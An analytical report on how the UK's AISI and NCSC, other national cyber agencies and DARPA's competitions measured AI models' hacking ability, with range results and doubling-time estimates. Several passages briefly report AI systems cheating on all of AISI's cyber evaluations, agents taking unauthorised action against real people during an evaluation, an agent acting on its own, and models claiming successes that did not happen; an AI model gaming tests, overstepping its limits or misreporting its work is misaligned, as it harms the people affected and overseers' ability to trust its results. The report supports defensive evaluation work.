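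| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Finished 6 of 10 | Finished 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 | No completion reported |

Mythos's average attempt got as far as Opus 4.6's best one. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the company range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI saw hacking ability emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer could release a much better hacking tool without meaning to make one, and someone would have to test ordinary new models to notice.

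Ten attempts is a small sample. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The rise from three completions by the older version of Mythos to six by the newer one could therefore be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved.

In AISI's range, the attacker started with access to the simulated company's network. The company had no security staff watching and none of the defensive software that many real networks run, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

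### How AISI measures the trend

AISI estimates the speed of progress from a set of shorter tasks, separate from the ranges. It defines each task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. It then finds the task length at which a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. Finally, AISI fits a curve through the leading models' results to estimate how long this length takes to double.

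In November 2025, the estimated doubling time for task length was eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The change raises the implied growth from 2.8 times a year to 5.9 times. At the newer rate, starting two years late would have meant missing about five doublings instead of three, which is more than a thirtyfold increase in task length.

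Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, by more than the tests could properly measure. If Sonnet 4.5 was typical of the leading models of its time, the February trend would put a model released in April 2026 at about 40 minutes. Mythos completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI had no harder tasks of greater length to set, so it could not find the task length at which Mythos would start to fail.

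The 4.7-month figure is a rough estimate. It relies on only six tasks at the long end of the range, few people had been timed on those tasks, and AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) to keep scores comparable over time. AISI reported later in 2026 that raising such caps changes the apparent rate of progress. But the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was dropped, and results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar figure of 4.2 months for the broader field of software engineering. Both groups could be wrong about the exact speed, but both are unlikely to be wrong that the doubling takes months rather than years.

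### Zero Energy

Since April, AISI has built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route that the designers deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

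In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Although the sample is small, a true success rate below about 74 per cent in this setting would be surprising. But the setting favoured the model. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. It is better evidence of what an attacker could do by getting round the safeguards, or by waiting for a similar model that anyone can download and modify.

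In eight months, the best models went from occasionally taking over a weak network to reliably taking over a stronger one. AISI has had to keep replacing its tests to measure this progress. A cyber agency that bought one range in 2024 and never updated it would now learn almost nothing from it about the leading models.

### From scores to advice

In the spring, the NCSC used AISI's numbers most directly in "Why cyber defenders need to be ready for frontier AI", the joint post that the anonymous notes draw on. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced the post as the defensive counterpart to AISI's research on attacks, covering how AI could help defenders find weaknesses, investigate threats and respond to intrusions.

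The post argued that money was replacing expertise as the main limit on attackers, because models had gone from fewer than two steps to nearly 16 and a full attempt cost £65. Defenders should assume that some attackers already had capable AI tools. But defenders keep one advantage, because they control their own networks and can arrange them to make intruders easier to spot. The NCSC recommended that they use this advantage by knowing what equipment they own, restricting who has access to it, configuring it securely and keeping detailed logs.

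This evidence showed how far a named model got, what the attempt cost and how quickly both were changing. The NCSC's forecasts of 2024 and 2025 had included no such measurements, and had rated AI's help to attackers in words such as "moderate uplift".

*AI cyber threats* (2026), an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April from the science secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, also cited AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at cyber attacks than any model AISI had assessed before. The letter referred readers to the NCSC for help and asked them to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain the basic Cyber Essentials certificate and sign up to the NCSC's free warning service. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, wrote a separate letter in the Financial Times, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber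 threats* (2026).

The ministers Kendall and Jarvis stated AISI's estimate less carefully than AISI had. They wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months. AISI had measured only the length of certain hacking tasks, and its February estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is closer to five. The ministers may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos, but if they rounded the February one down to four, they raised the implied growth from about six times a year to eight. A week later, Ofcom, the communications regulator, understated Mythos's abilities in a letter to operators of essential services. It described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities, although Mythos was the first model to finish the range.

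The tests changed the advice itself very little in April. Kendall and Jarvis said that the steps against AI-driven attacks were the same ones the government recommended for traditional attacks, so the tests mainly gave people a reason to hurry. The effect was stronger by December, when the NCSC based its most urgent public statement about AI on an experiment that AISI had run. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh wrote in a post for the NCSC that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC called the result a significant step up and told IT teams to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also reported the NCSC's call for organisations to reassess their resilience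 now.

Such tests can also warn defenders of what criminals will soon be able to run for themselves. Attackers can strip the safeguards from models with downloadable weights, and these models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from the six to ten that AISI measured through most of 2025. If the gap holds, a test of a new closed model gives defenders a few months' notice.

### The government's hackathons

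The NCSC did take part in hands-on work with AI models in 2026, but the purpose was to defend systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the science ministry, ran weekly hackathons in which government staff used frontier models to look for flaws in government software. The pilot ran for a month across nine organisations, with help from AISI and NCSC specialists, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

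The teams searched public code, since British government departments publish much of their software by default. The pilot was easy to start because this code had been checked before publication, so the teams could send it to an AI company with little further review. GC3 gave them access to models and let them build their own tools. One team passed each collection of code through six AI stages, each challenging the previous stage's conclusions, and a person then checked the results. Another ran conventional scanners first and had models investigate the leads, including whether several small weaknesses could combine into a serious attack. A third wrote its method as five sets of instructions for Claude, so that other staff could repeat the audit.

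The teams together reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some were critical, including weaknesses that let an outsider bypass a login or run code on a government machine. Departments fixed all the critical ones, and GC3 found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The most instructive flaw was in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic tasks when something happens to a piece of shared code. Someone who wants to change the code submits a proposal, called a pull request, and GitHub normally restricts what a stranger's proposal can set off. Here, a comment on a proposal could also start the tasks, and the restriction did not cover comments. The automation copied text from the comment into its settings, and a later step ran that text as a command. A stranger could therefore have run a command on the machine handling the tasks by typing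 it into a comment box, and might then have stolen access keys, approved changes to the code, or gained the status of a trusted contributor. Each part looks fairly harmless alone, so finding the flaw meant following the comment through all of them. GC3 reported that models could trace problems across separate services in a way that traditional scanners cannot.

GC3 warned that a high score on tests like AISI's "does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities". The pilot supports this in one respect. Models produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them, so checking became the bottleneck, and each confirmed flaw still had to go through the usual repair process. Capture-the-flag scores don't measure how much checking and repair a model's findings will require.

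The pilot's numbers can't show how much AI helped, because GC3 had no comparison group of similar staff searching similar code with ordinary tools. The total of 407 includes both new discoveries and weaknesses that departments already understood and had mitigated, and GC3 did not publish how many there were of each. It also did not publish the number of false alarms or the hours people spent checking. The £32 per finding covers only tokens, and staff time probably cost much more.

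The same problem affects GC3's conclusion that the choice of model matters less than how people use it. Its teams worked on different code with different methods, so nobody could separate the effect of the model from the effects of other factors. AISI's research supports the claim for scanning code, but extending it to unaided attacks would be a mistake. On Zero Energy, one OpenAI model failed every attempt, while two later ones succeeded in every completed run.

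A second phase will bring in more departments, more models and code that is not public. That would be a good chance to randomly assign half the code to teams with scanners alone and half to teams with scanners and AI. Assessors could judge each finding without knowing which group had made it. If the organisers planted some flaws in advance, they would also learn how many each group missed.

AISI has moved in the same direction. Its paper *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers used models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own research platform. The separation between an institute that measures and an agency that defends is therefore less strict than the published division of labour implies.

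### Unable to test, or no need to?

The NCSC may have left such tests to AISI because it could not run them itself or because AISI was already running them. Its published advice would look the same in both cases, so what the tests required is better evidence of which reason applied.

Much of what AISI used to test models was for sale. The security company SpecterOps designed and built the ranges, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes AISI's thanks for the work and an offer of dozens of ready-made scenarios. AISI also commissioned some of its capture-the-flag challenges. Attempts on the company range cost about £65 each, which any government department could afford. The seven models in the March paper were all on the market by then, so testing them did not require early access. The NCSC employs people who understand intrusions very well, which is presumably why AISI consulted it about the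 harder ranges.

Other parts are harder to buy. AISI had been building its tests since 2023 and had learned how their results can mislead. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a newcomer who trusted the scores could easily misjudge the models. The tests can also do harm. That summer AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation. An agency used to handling dangerous software on isolated networks might have contained its models better, although the public might then have been less likely to hear about a failure. On 4 August the NCSC again gave advice, responding to recent incidents in AI evaluations with a call for stronger safeguards and continuous oversight, as the UK Defence Journal reported.

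The NCSC's other activity in 2026 suggests that it could work with the models and wanted to. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, an NCSC official said that people in government were finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months. According to Futurescot, the NCSC has also set out a vision of national defence in which "red" AI agents search for weaknesses and "blue" agents repel attacks. An agency that builds red agents has to find out how well they attack, so it would need something close to a capability test for its own purposes.

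The second explanation is therefore more convincing for 2026. The NCSC had relevant skills, the equipment was cheap, and it had little reason to pay for a second set of ranges when it could help design AISI's. It is much less clear that this was true in 2023 or 2024, because all the hands-on work described here came after AISI had spent more than two years developing its methods, and AISI's specialists attended the hackathons.

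The NCSC also might not have wanted the results. Its advice to businesses in April 2026 would have been almost the same without them, and finding flaws in government code does not require comparing every major model before release. Without AISI, the NCSC would probably still have been using frontier models on government code by the middle of 2026, because Mythos and GPT-5.5 gave it a strong reason to. It seems less likely that it would have tested rival developers' models before release with their safeguards switched off, because it would have needed the companies' consent and in 2023 had no pressing reason of its own to ask for it.

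## Cyber agencies in Germany, France, Australia and New Zealand

Britain's NCSC could leave model testing to AISI for almost all of the time since 2023, so its record isn't evidence of what a cyber agency does when nobody else is testing. Germany, France, Australia and New Zealand are closer to that situation, because each had no institute for some or all of those years.

| Country | Cyber agency | AI safety institute |
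|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), a civilian agency under the interior ministry | From summer 2026, consisting at first of the BSI and the Federal Network Agency |
| France | ANSSI, part of the secretariat that coordinates national security for the prime minister | INESIA, from January 2025, a partnership that includes ANSSI and that the same secretariat helps to run |
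| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the signals intelligence service | Announced in November 2025, to open in early 2026 |
| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence service | No public sign of one by mid-2026 |

### Germany before its institute

The BSI published *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?*, a study of AI-assisted hacking, on 23 April 2024, three months after the British NCSC's first forecast. The BSI reviewed the AI tools and research projects that attackers could already use, then judged how the threat might develop. It wrote that the limits of large language models were still unexplored and that it was unclear how disruptive the models would be.

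Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, found that language models lowered the barriers to hacking, mainly by writing convincing phishing messages and simple malicious code. It had not found any AI that could write advanced, previously unknown malware on its own, according to heise online's *BSI*. It also reported that attackers were training models on leaked passwords to make better guesses, and that researchers had shown how to hide malware in a neural network's parameters with hardly any effect on the network's performance.

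The BSI thought that agents able to break into any system on their own did not exist and were "unlikely" to appear in the near future, in heise online's translation. The English version of the press text, which appears in Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2024), uses "highly unlikely" instead. On the British yardstick, those terms would mean roughly 30 and 15 per cent respectively, but the difference may come only from the translation. Either way, the judgement held up for a while, since the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected 17 months later still needed people.

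The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said the assessment assumed "no significant breakthroughs" in AI in the near future. The NCSC had made almost the same assumption in January. Both agencies expected better phishing and partial automation, and the main difference was the NCSC's warning about ransomware. The news site heise online overstated the difference when it called the BSI strikingly less alarmist than the NCSC.

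In a separate overview for companies and public authorities, the BSI (2024) described the risks that organisations take on when they use generative AI themselves. This overview also did not measure how much the models helped attackers.

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Plattner said the BSI had not yet been able to test the model but had learned how it worked in a personal conversation with the developers, according to heise online's *Anthropic AI Mythos*. On that basis, Plattner expected "upheavals" in how organisations deal with software flaws. Plattner thought that if developers used such tools consistently, there might in the medium term be no unknown flaws of the classic kind left, and attackers would have to find other ways in. Plattner said the BSI took Anthropic's announcements very seriously, *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026)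 reported. AISI published its tests of Mythos that same month.

Germans who wanted an independent measurement used the British one. *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a lobbying letter dated 7 May, cited AISI's 32-step range as evidence that Germany and Europe had paid too little attention to the danger. In June, *Deutsches AI Security Institut auf Weltklasseniveau* (2026), by the digital industry association Bitkom, argued that the federal government didn't know in enough detail what frontier models could do. Bitkom was campaigning for a German institute, so it had a reason to stress the gap, but Plattner's remark about Mythos supports its claim.

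### The BSI as half of an institute

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI safety and security institute, two years after the country endorsed a declaration in Seoul supporting such bodies. The institute began as a "virtual" institution that drew on existing staff, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The BSI took charge of security, and the Federal Network Agency, which also enforces much of the EU's AI Act in Germany, took charge of safety. This initial team was already at work in early August, before the formal announcement on 31 August. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (invest-in.berlin, 2026) reports that the institute's staff are examining leading models for cyber risks and, increasingly, for loss of control.

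Germany chose its cyber agency, the BSI, to test models for hacking ability. This was apparently not a new role, since Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* reports that the BSI had mainly carried out such tasks before. That suggests a cyber agency is a natural choice for the work if no institute exists. But the BSI lacked access to Mythos in April, and an agency assigned to test a model can do little without access to it.

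Pralle and colleagues think the arrangement could make it harder to get access to models. The BSI has enforcement powers in information security, and the Network Agency can ask the European Commission to act against a developer under the AI Act. A company might therefore worry that a model it voluntarily shares for testing will be used as evidence against it. Pralle and colleagues suggest giving the two agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer, but this will be difficult while the institute consists of those two agencies. The BSI has tried to reassure companies by saying that the institute will not regulate.

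Industry groups make the same argument, and the worry seems reasonable even though they have an obvious interest in keeping regulators away from unreleased models. It applies less to Britain, because the NCSC advises companies and does not regulate them. An NCSC testing programme would have faced one fewer obstacle than a German one, even if some developers disliked the link to GCHQ.

The BSI continued to issue warnings while the institute was forming. Silicon Saxony's *Dresden Institute for Data Protection* (2026) quotes a security advisory in which the BSI said that AI "significantly reduces the effort, time required, and barriers to entry" for attackers. In early August, the BSI and the domestic intelligence service issued a joint warning after an OpenAI agent acted on its own, according to n-tv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026).

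Its annual report that November contained a good deal of measurement, but of attacks and not of models. In the BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026), the agency raised its description of the situation from "tense" to "tense to critical", partly because of AI. Compared with the previous reporting period:

- scans for vulnerable systems rose by 57 per cent
- attacks that exploit software flaws rose by 48 per cent
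- new vulnerabilities and weaknesses rose by 35 per cent
- new malware variants spread by email fell by 20 per cent.

Part of the data on scans comes from a honeypot, a decoy that records attempts to connect to it. Its records do not show whether an AI agent or an ordinary script made each attempt. The BSI attributed the worsening partly to AI agents that find flaws, write exploits and chain several flaws together. That is plausible, but the BSI also noted that attackers had already been moving from email to exploiting flaws for several years, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

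The BSI's figures, which no capability test could have supplied, help answer whether attackers are exploiting the many newly found flaws, a question the British evidence left open. In the German data, exploitation rose faster than the number of flaws. This is some evidence for the NCSC's forecast of more attacks on unpatched systems, although the two countries may be counting different things, since a sensor also records attacks that fail.

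### France puts models in a road tunnel

France's AI safety institute, INESIA, is a partnership between ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory, and PEReN, a government unit of data scientists who study digital platforms. It has no separate premises or legal status. ANSSI therefore helped to test models as a member of the institute, with colleagues who knew machine learning better than cyber agency staff normally do.

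The partners made their work public in December 2026. At a scientific day, INESIA presented its research on how AI affects the security of critical information systems, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN also published a report on hands-on tests, described in Boero's *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (2026). Some tests involved flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and a forged signature. In another test, AI models took control of the ventilation fans in a replica of a road tunnel.

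Boero reports that the models stumbled as often as they impressed, and that they still claimed successes that had not happened. Claude had shown the same fault in the 2025 espionage campaign. A score based on a model's own account would be too high, so testers have to check the fans themselves.

Of the four countries, France provides the clearest case of a cyber agency that tested models and published the results. The choice of a tunnel fits ANSSI's responsibility for protecting critical infrastructure, which gives it a natural interest in what a model can do to a ventilation system. AISI also has an industrial range, so the subject isn't unique to cyber agencies, but an agency working alone might well have put most of its effort into industrial systems. The French case provides little evidence about whether ANSSI would have begun testing without INESIA, which was almost two years old when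 the report came out.

The European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, is a better example on that point. Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reported in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* that ENISA was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to assess their cyber risks. ENISA got access late and also had a technical incident. The EU has an AI Office that oversees advanced models, so ENISA was not the only European body with an interest in testing, but it still wanted to try the models itself.

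The European Commission plans to go further by inviting proposals for an EU centre to evaluate AI in cyber security, which it expects to be ready in 2027. It says the plan will build up European expertise, and presumably it did not think the existing arrangements were enough.

### Advice from Australia and New Zealand

Australia's ASD wrote mostly about using AI safely. In January 2024, when Australia had no AI safety institute, ASD led an international guide for organisations adopting AI, which covered dangers such as poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. By June 2026 the government had announced an institute, and ASD's best-known contribution on frontier models was signing a joint statement with allied agencies, which also gave advice. The institute therefore made no obvious difference to what ASD published, but it was too new for this to mean much. ASD is a signals intelligence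 service, so it could have tested models in secret both before and after the institute was announced.

New Zealand's NCSC responded to Mythos on 23 April 2026 with *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*. The paper's only evidence about a particular model comes from Anthropic. It reports that "Anthropic says" Mythos can find zero-day vulnerabilities and turn them into working exploits. It then lists questions for senior leaders to ask their security teams, such as whether they could cope with installing fixes more often.

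The NCSC was less careful in a later quarterly report, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. It again attributed the claim about exploits to Anthropic, but it stated as fact that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, a number that also came from Anthropic. An agency that cannot run a model has no way to check such a claim, and officials can easily leave out the source when they repeat it.

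The April guidance also made an unsourced technical judgement. The agency wrote that other frontier models could find flaws but that creating a working exploit was "not an automated process". Within weeks AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had taken over the same simulated company network as Mythos. This doesn't prove the agency wrong, because it was writing about exploits for newly found flaws, which is a somewhat different task. But readers of the guidance might reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a special case, which soon stopped being true.

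By 18 June, the New Zealand NCSC had moved from questions for executives to instructions for technical staff. Its *Frontier AI* (2026) told organisations to assume that attackers will get in. It said that those using AI to search their own code should run it in an isolated environment with few permissions and have a process for weeding out false alarms. It also warned that a commercial AI service may send source code to the vendor. As evidence of what the models could do, it cited "significant industry reporting". An agency could give this sensible advice without testing models on a cyber range.

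### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning. Six officials signed it, including two from the United States, for the NSA and CISA. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they wrote that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

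The agencies gave a timescale of months without specifying what would happen in that time. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took them to mean that advanced hacking abilities would be broadly available to the public within the year. That is a reasonable reading, but a company director could equally take it as the time left to improve the firm's defences. Later in the statement, the agencies also used "months" for a separate claim about how quickly assumptions about cyber risk go out of date.

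The agencies gave no evidence for any of these readings. They named no model, cited no test or incident, and did not say how likely the central claim was, although the British NCSC uses a yardstick for stating probabilities. CyberScoop observed that they also did not specifically cite classified sources or methods, and that independent experts had been giving similar warnings for months.

The claim of "months" was well founded, but readers had to look elsewhere for the evidence. Much of it came from AISI, which had published its estimate of the models' doubling time a month earlier. There was also evidence for CyberScoop's reading. Downloadable models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, according to AISI's figures, or by six to eight months in general, according to CyberScoop. Counting from April, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and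 December 2026.

The agreement among the five countries that signed is closer to one assessment with wide support than to five separate ones. The agencies described their partnership as "deep and transparent", and partners who share information tend to reach the same conclusion. New Zealand's agency had been relying on Anthropic and industry reports only days before it signed.

Despite the urgency, the agencies recommended steps that they admitted "are not new": exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing fixes faster, replacing unsupported equipment, tightening access and rehearsing for incidents. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the US House Homeland Security Committee, said the statement underscored warnings that China was months or even weeks from matching American frontier models, though the statement does not mention China.

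### Why a small agency's silence proves little

Test results are easy to share, so a country may leave testing to an ally. New Zealand's record therefore does not show that cyber agencies test models only when an institute makes them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing programme costs a country €10 million a year. The results are worth €15 million to that country if nobody else tests, but a second programme adds only €3 million of value if an ally already publishes good results. A sensible government would leave the testing to its ally, but start its own programme if the ally stopped. An observer who saw only the years when the ally was testing could learn that a second programme was not worth its cost, but not whether the country would test if nobody else did.

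Pralle and colleagues write that Germany depends substantially on what partner institutes are willing to share until its own new institute is fully built up. Catching up is also expensive. Britain's AISI has £66 million a year and pays better than the rest of the civil service. Most German proposals ask for between €60 million and €75 million. Britain and the United States would have had more reason than New Zealand to pay such sums, because they have larger intelligence services and more to lose.

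The explanation fits New Zealand less well. British ministers had cited AISI's finding on Mythos in an open letter on 15 April, but eight days later New Zealand's agency relied on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic would probably have published that report even if no institute had existed, so without institutes a small agency would most likely rely on the developer's claims. A larger agency might be less willing to do so, since the developer is also selling the product.

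The BSI's study of April 2024 reviewed existing research instead of testing models. This choice is harder to explain by reliance on AI safety institutes' results, because AISI had published hardly any by then and Germany had no institute. Anyone could also buy access to the leading models of the day. The BSI is a civilian agency that speaks fairly openly about its work, so a large secret testing programme is less likely there than at ASD or the NSA. The study is therefore some evidence that a capable cyber agency would not have started testing early without institutes. That evidence is weaker because the BSI knew Britain and the United States had just founded institutes, and could expect to see their results eventually. The models were also poor at hacking at the time, so the BSI had little to lose by waiting.

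Lack of access explains some of the later silence. The BSI could not have tested Mythos in early April 2026 without Anthropic's permission. But lack of access doesn't explain why an agency would not test models already on sale, such as the seven that AISI compared in its March paper.

None of these countries is a clean control group either. Germany modelled its institute partly on AISI, and France founded INESIA after Britain had made such bodies fashionable, so Britain's 2023 decision to create AISI affected what the German and French cyber agencies did later. ENISA and the BSI both moved towards hands-on testing in 2026, after Mythos had alarmed governments across Europe. AISI's published results contributed to that alarm, but Anthropic's announcement was enough to worry the BSI before the agency had tested anything. A sufficiently frightening model would probably have led some cyber agencies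 to start testing without an institute's example, but only after the model existed, and its developer would have decided who could test it.

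## DARPA's competitions for machines that find and fix software flaws

The US government funded large public measurements of automated hacking years before any AI model alarmed a cyber agency. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran two competitions for machines that find and repair software flaws without human help. The first ended in 2016 and the second in 2025. DARPA funds research and does not defend networks or gather intelligence, so it is not a cyber agency. But like the NSA, it is part of the Defense Department, and it launched both competitions before the first AI safety institute opened.

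### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013 and spent $55 million on it, according to Reuters' *Geeks win millions for teaching computers to battle each other* (2016). Over 100 teams entered. In the qualifying round, their machines had 24 hours to analyse 131 unfamiliar programs, and the best seven competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, records 96 rounds in just over nine hours.

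The final was a game of capture the flag. Each machine defended a server, and all the servers ran the same small programs, which the organisers had written for the contest with flaws in them. A machine could repair its own copies and attack its rivals', while a referee kept sending ordinary requests to check that the programs still worked.

An attack counted only if the machine proved it in one of two ways. It could crash a rival's program while forcing agreed values into the processor, including the address of the next instruction. This kind of crash stood for an attacker taking control. Or it could read four bytes from a protected page of memory, which stood for stealing a secret.

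Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they designed. For every program in every round, the referee multiplied three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the program lost functions or slowed down.
- Security was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if any did.
- Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the machine successfully attacked.

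A machine that kept its program working, kept everyone out and broke into three rivals therefore scored 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3. Because the numbers were multiplied, a machine could not earn points by running a program that did nothing. Such a program would be perfectly secure, but its availability would be 0, making the whole score 0. Replacing a program also put a machine at a disadvantage, because the new version stayed offline for a round while rivals inspected it.

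That price turned out to matter a great deal. The machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs, so many repairs cost a round's points and prevented nothing. A security researcher, fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, recalculated the scores from DARPA's data and added an imaginary machine that never did anything:

| Machine | Points |
|---|---|
| Mayhem (first, $2 million) | 270,042 |
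| Xandra (second, $1 million) | 262,036 |
| Imaginary idle machine | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish (third, $750,000) | 254,452 |

The other four finalists also scored less than the estimate for the idle machine. That estimate may be too high, since some attacks that failed against repaired programs might have worked against unrepaired ones. Even so, the final scores are a poor guide to how well the machines could hack or repair. In the qualifying round, the organisers had launched their own attacks on every entry, and Price and colleagues thought that doing this again in the final would have better measured the machines' repairs.

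Some of the teams' most inventive tactics relied on their understanding of the rules. One team put a decoy flaw into most of its repaired programs. Rivals' analysis tools could easily find the flaw, but no attack could reach it on the hardware used in the final. Several opponents wasted attacks on it.

In DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Mike Walker, who ran the programme, claimed only a "proof of principle" that machines could defend software at machine speed. That claim holds up, because unassisted machines had found flaws in unfamiliar code, exploited them and written working repairs. They did this without the large language models that later worried governments.

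### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA announced its second competition on 9 August 2023, twelve weeks before Britain launched its AI Safety Institute. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to provide technology and expertise, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023). The White House presented the competition as part of "the responsible advancement of emerging technologies", and the same administration founded the US institute that November. The 2016 competition is therefore the clearer precedent, because neither the institutes nor the politics of AI safety influenced it.

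This time the organisers used real open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and planted flaws in it. They wrote most of the final's flaws by hand, modelled on old ones, so that an AI model could not simply have memorised the answers in training. Some tasks covered a whole project. Others covered a recent change to the code, as if a developer had just submitted it. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study by people who competed in the challenge or helped to run it, set out what a system could submit:

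| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a scanning tool's warning is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the findings that concern one flaw | −7 to 7 |

A patch earned three times as many points as a proof because it saves developers more work. For the first three types, points fell by half between the start of a task and its deadline. Wrong answers also reduced a system's total for a task, slightly at first and then more steeply. A system lost 6 per cent if half its answers were right, and 13 per cent if 40 per cent were right.

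The semifinal in August 2024 tested systems on versions of five widely used software projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. Nearly 40 systems took part, and together they found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, DARPA (2024) reported. Seven teams advanced to the final a year later, where their systems ran unaided for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit.

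| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million with 393 points. Trail of Bits, the firm that had worked with Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, came second with 219.

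The improvement between the rounds is large, but it doesn't reflect progress in AI alone. The teams had an extra year to work on their systems, the projects were different, and the organisers had changed the rules. In the semifinal, for instance, a system had to prove a flaw itself before it could earn points for patching it.

### Revised figures and a doubtful price

DARPA revised its headline results after the prize-giving. The slides that the programme manager, Andrew Carney, presented there put the number of planted flaws at 70, of which the systems had found 77 per cent and patched 61 per cent (Carney, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The organisers later concluded that there had been only 63. The correction, explained in an editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), raised both percentages without changing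 the number of flaws found or patched. A DARPA podcast still uses the figure of 70.

The corrected announcement contains another error. It says that teams patched 68 per cent of the vulnerabilities "identified", but the 43 they patched were 68 per cent of those planted and 80 per cent of the 54 that the systems found.

The reported number of real flaws has changed too. DARPA reported 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12. DARPA announced its total before it had finished disclosing the flaws to the software's maintainers, which may explain the difference.

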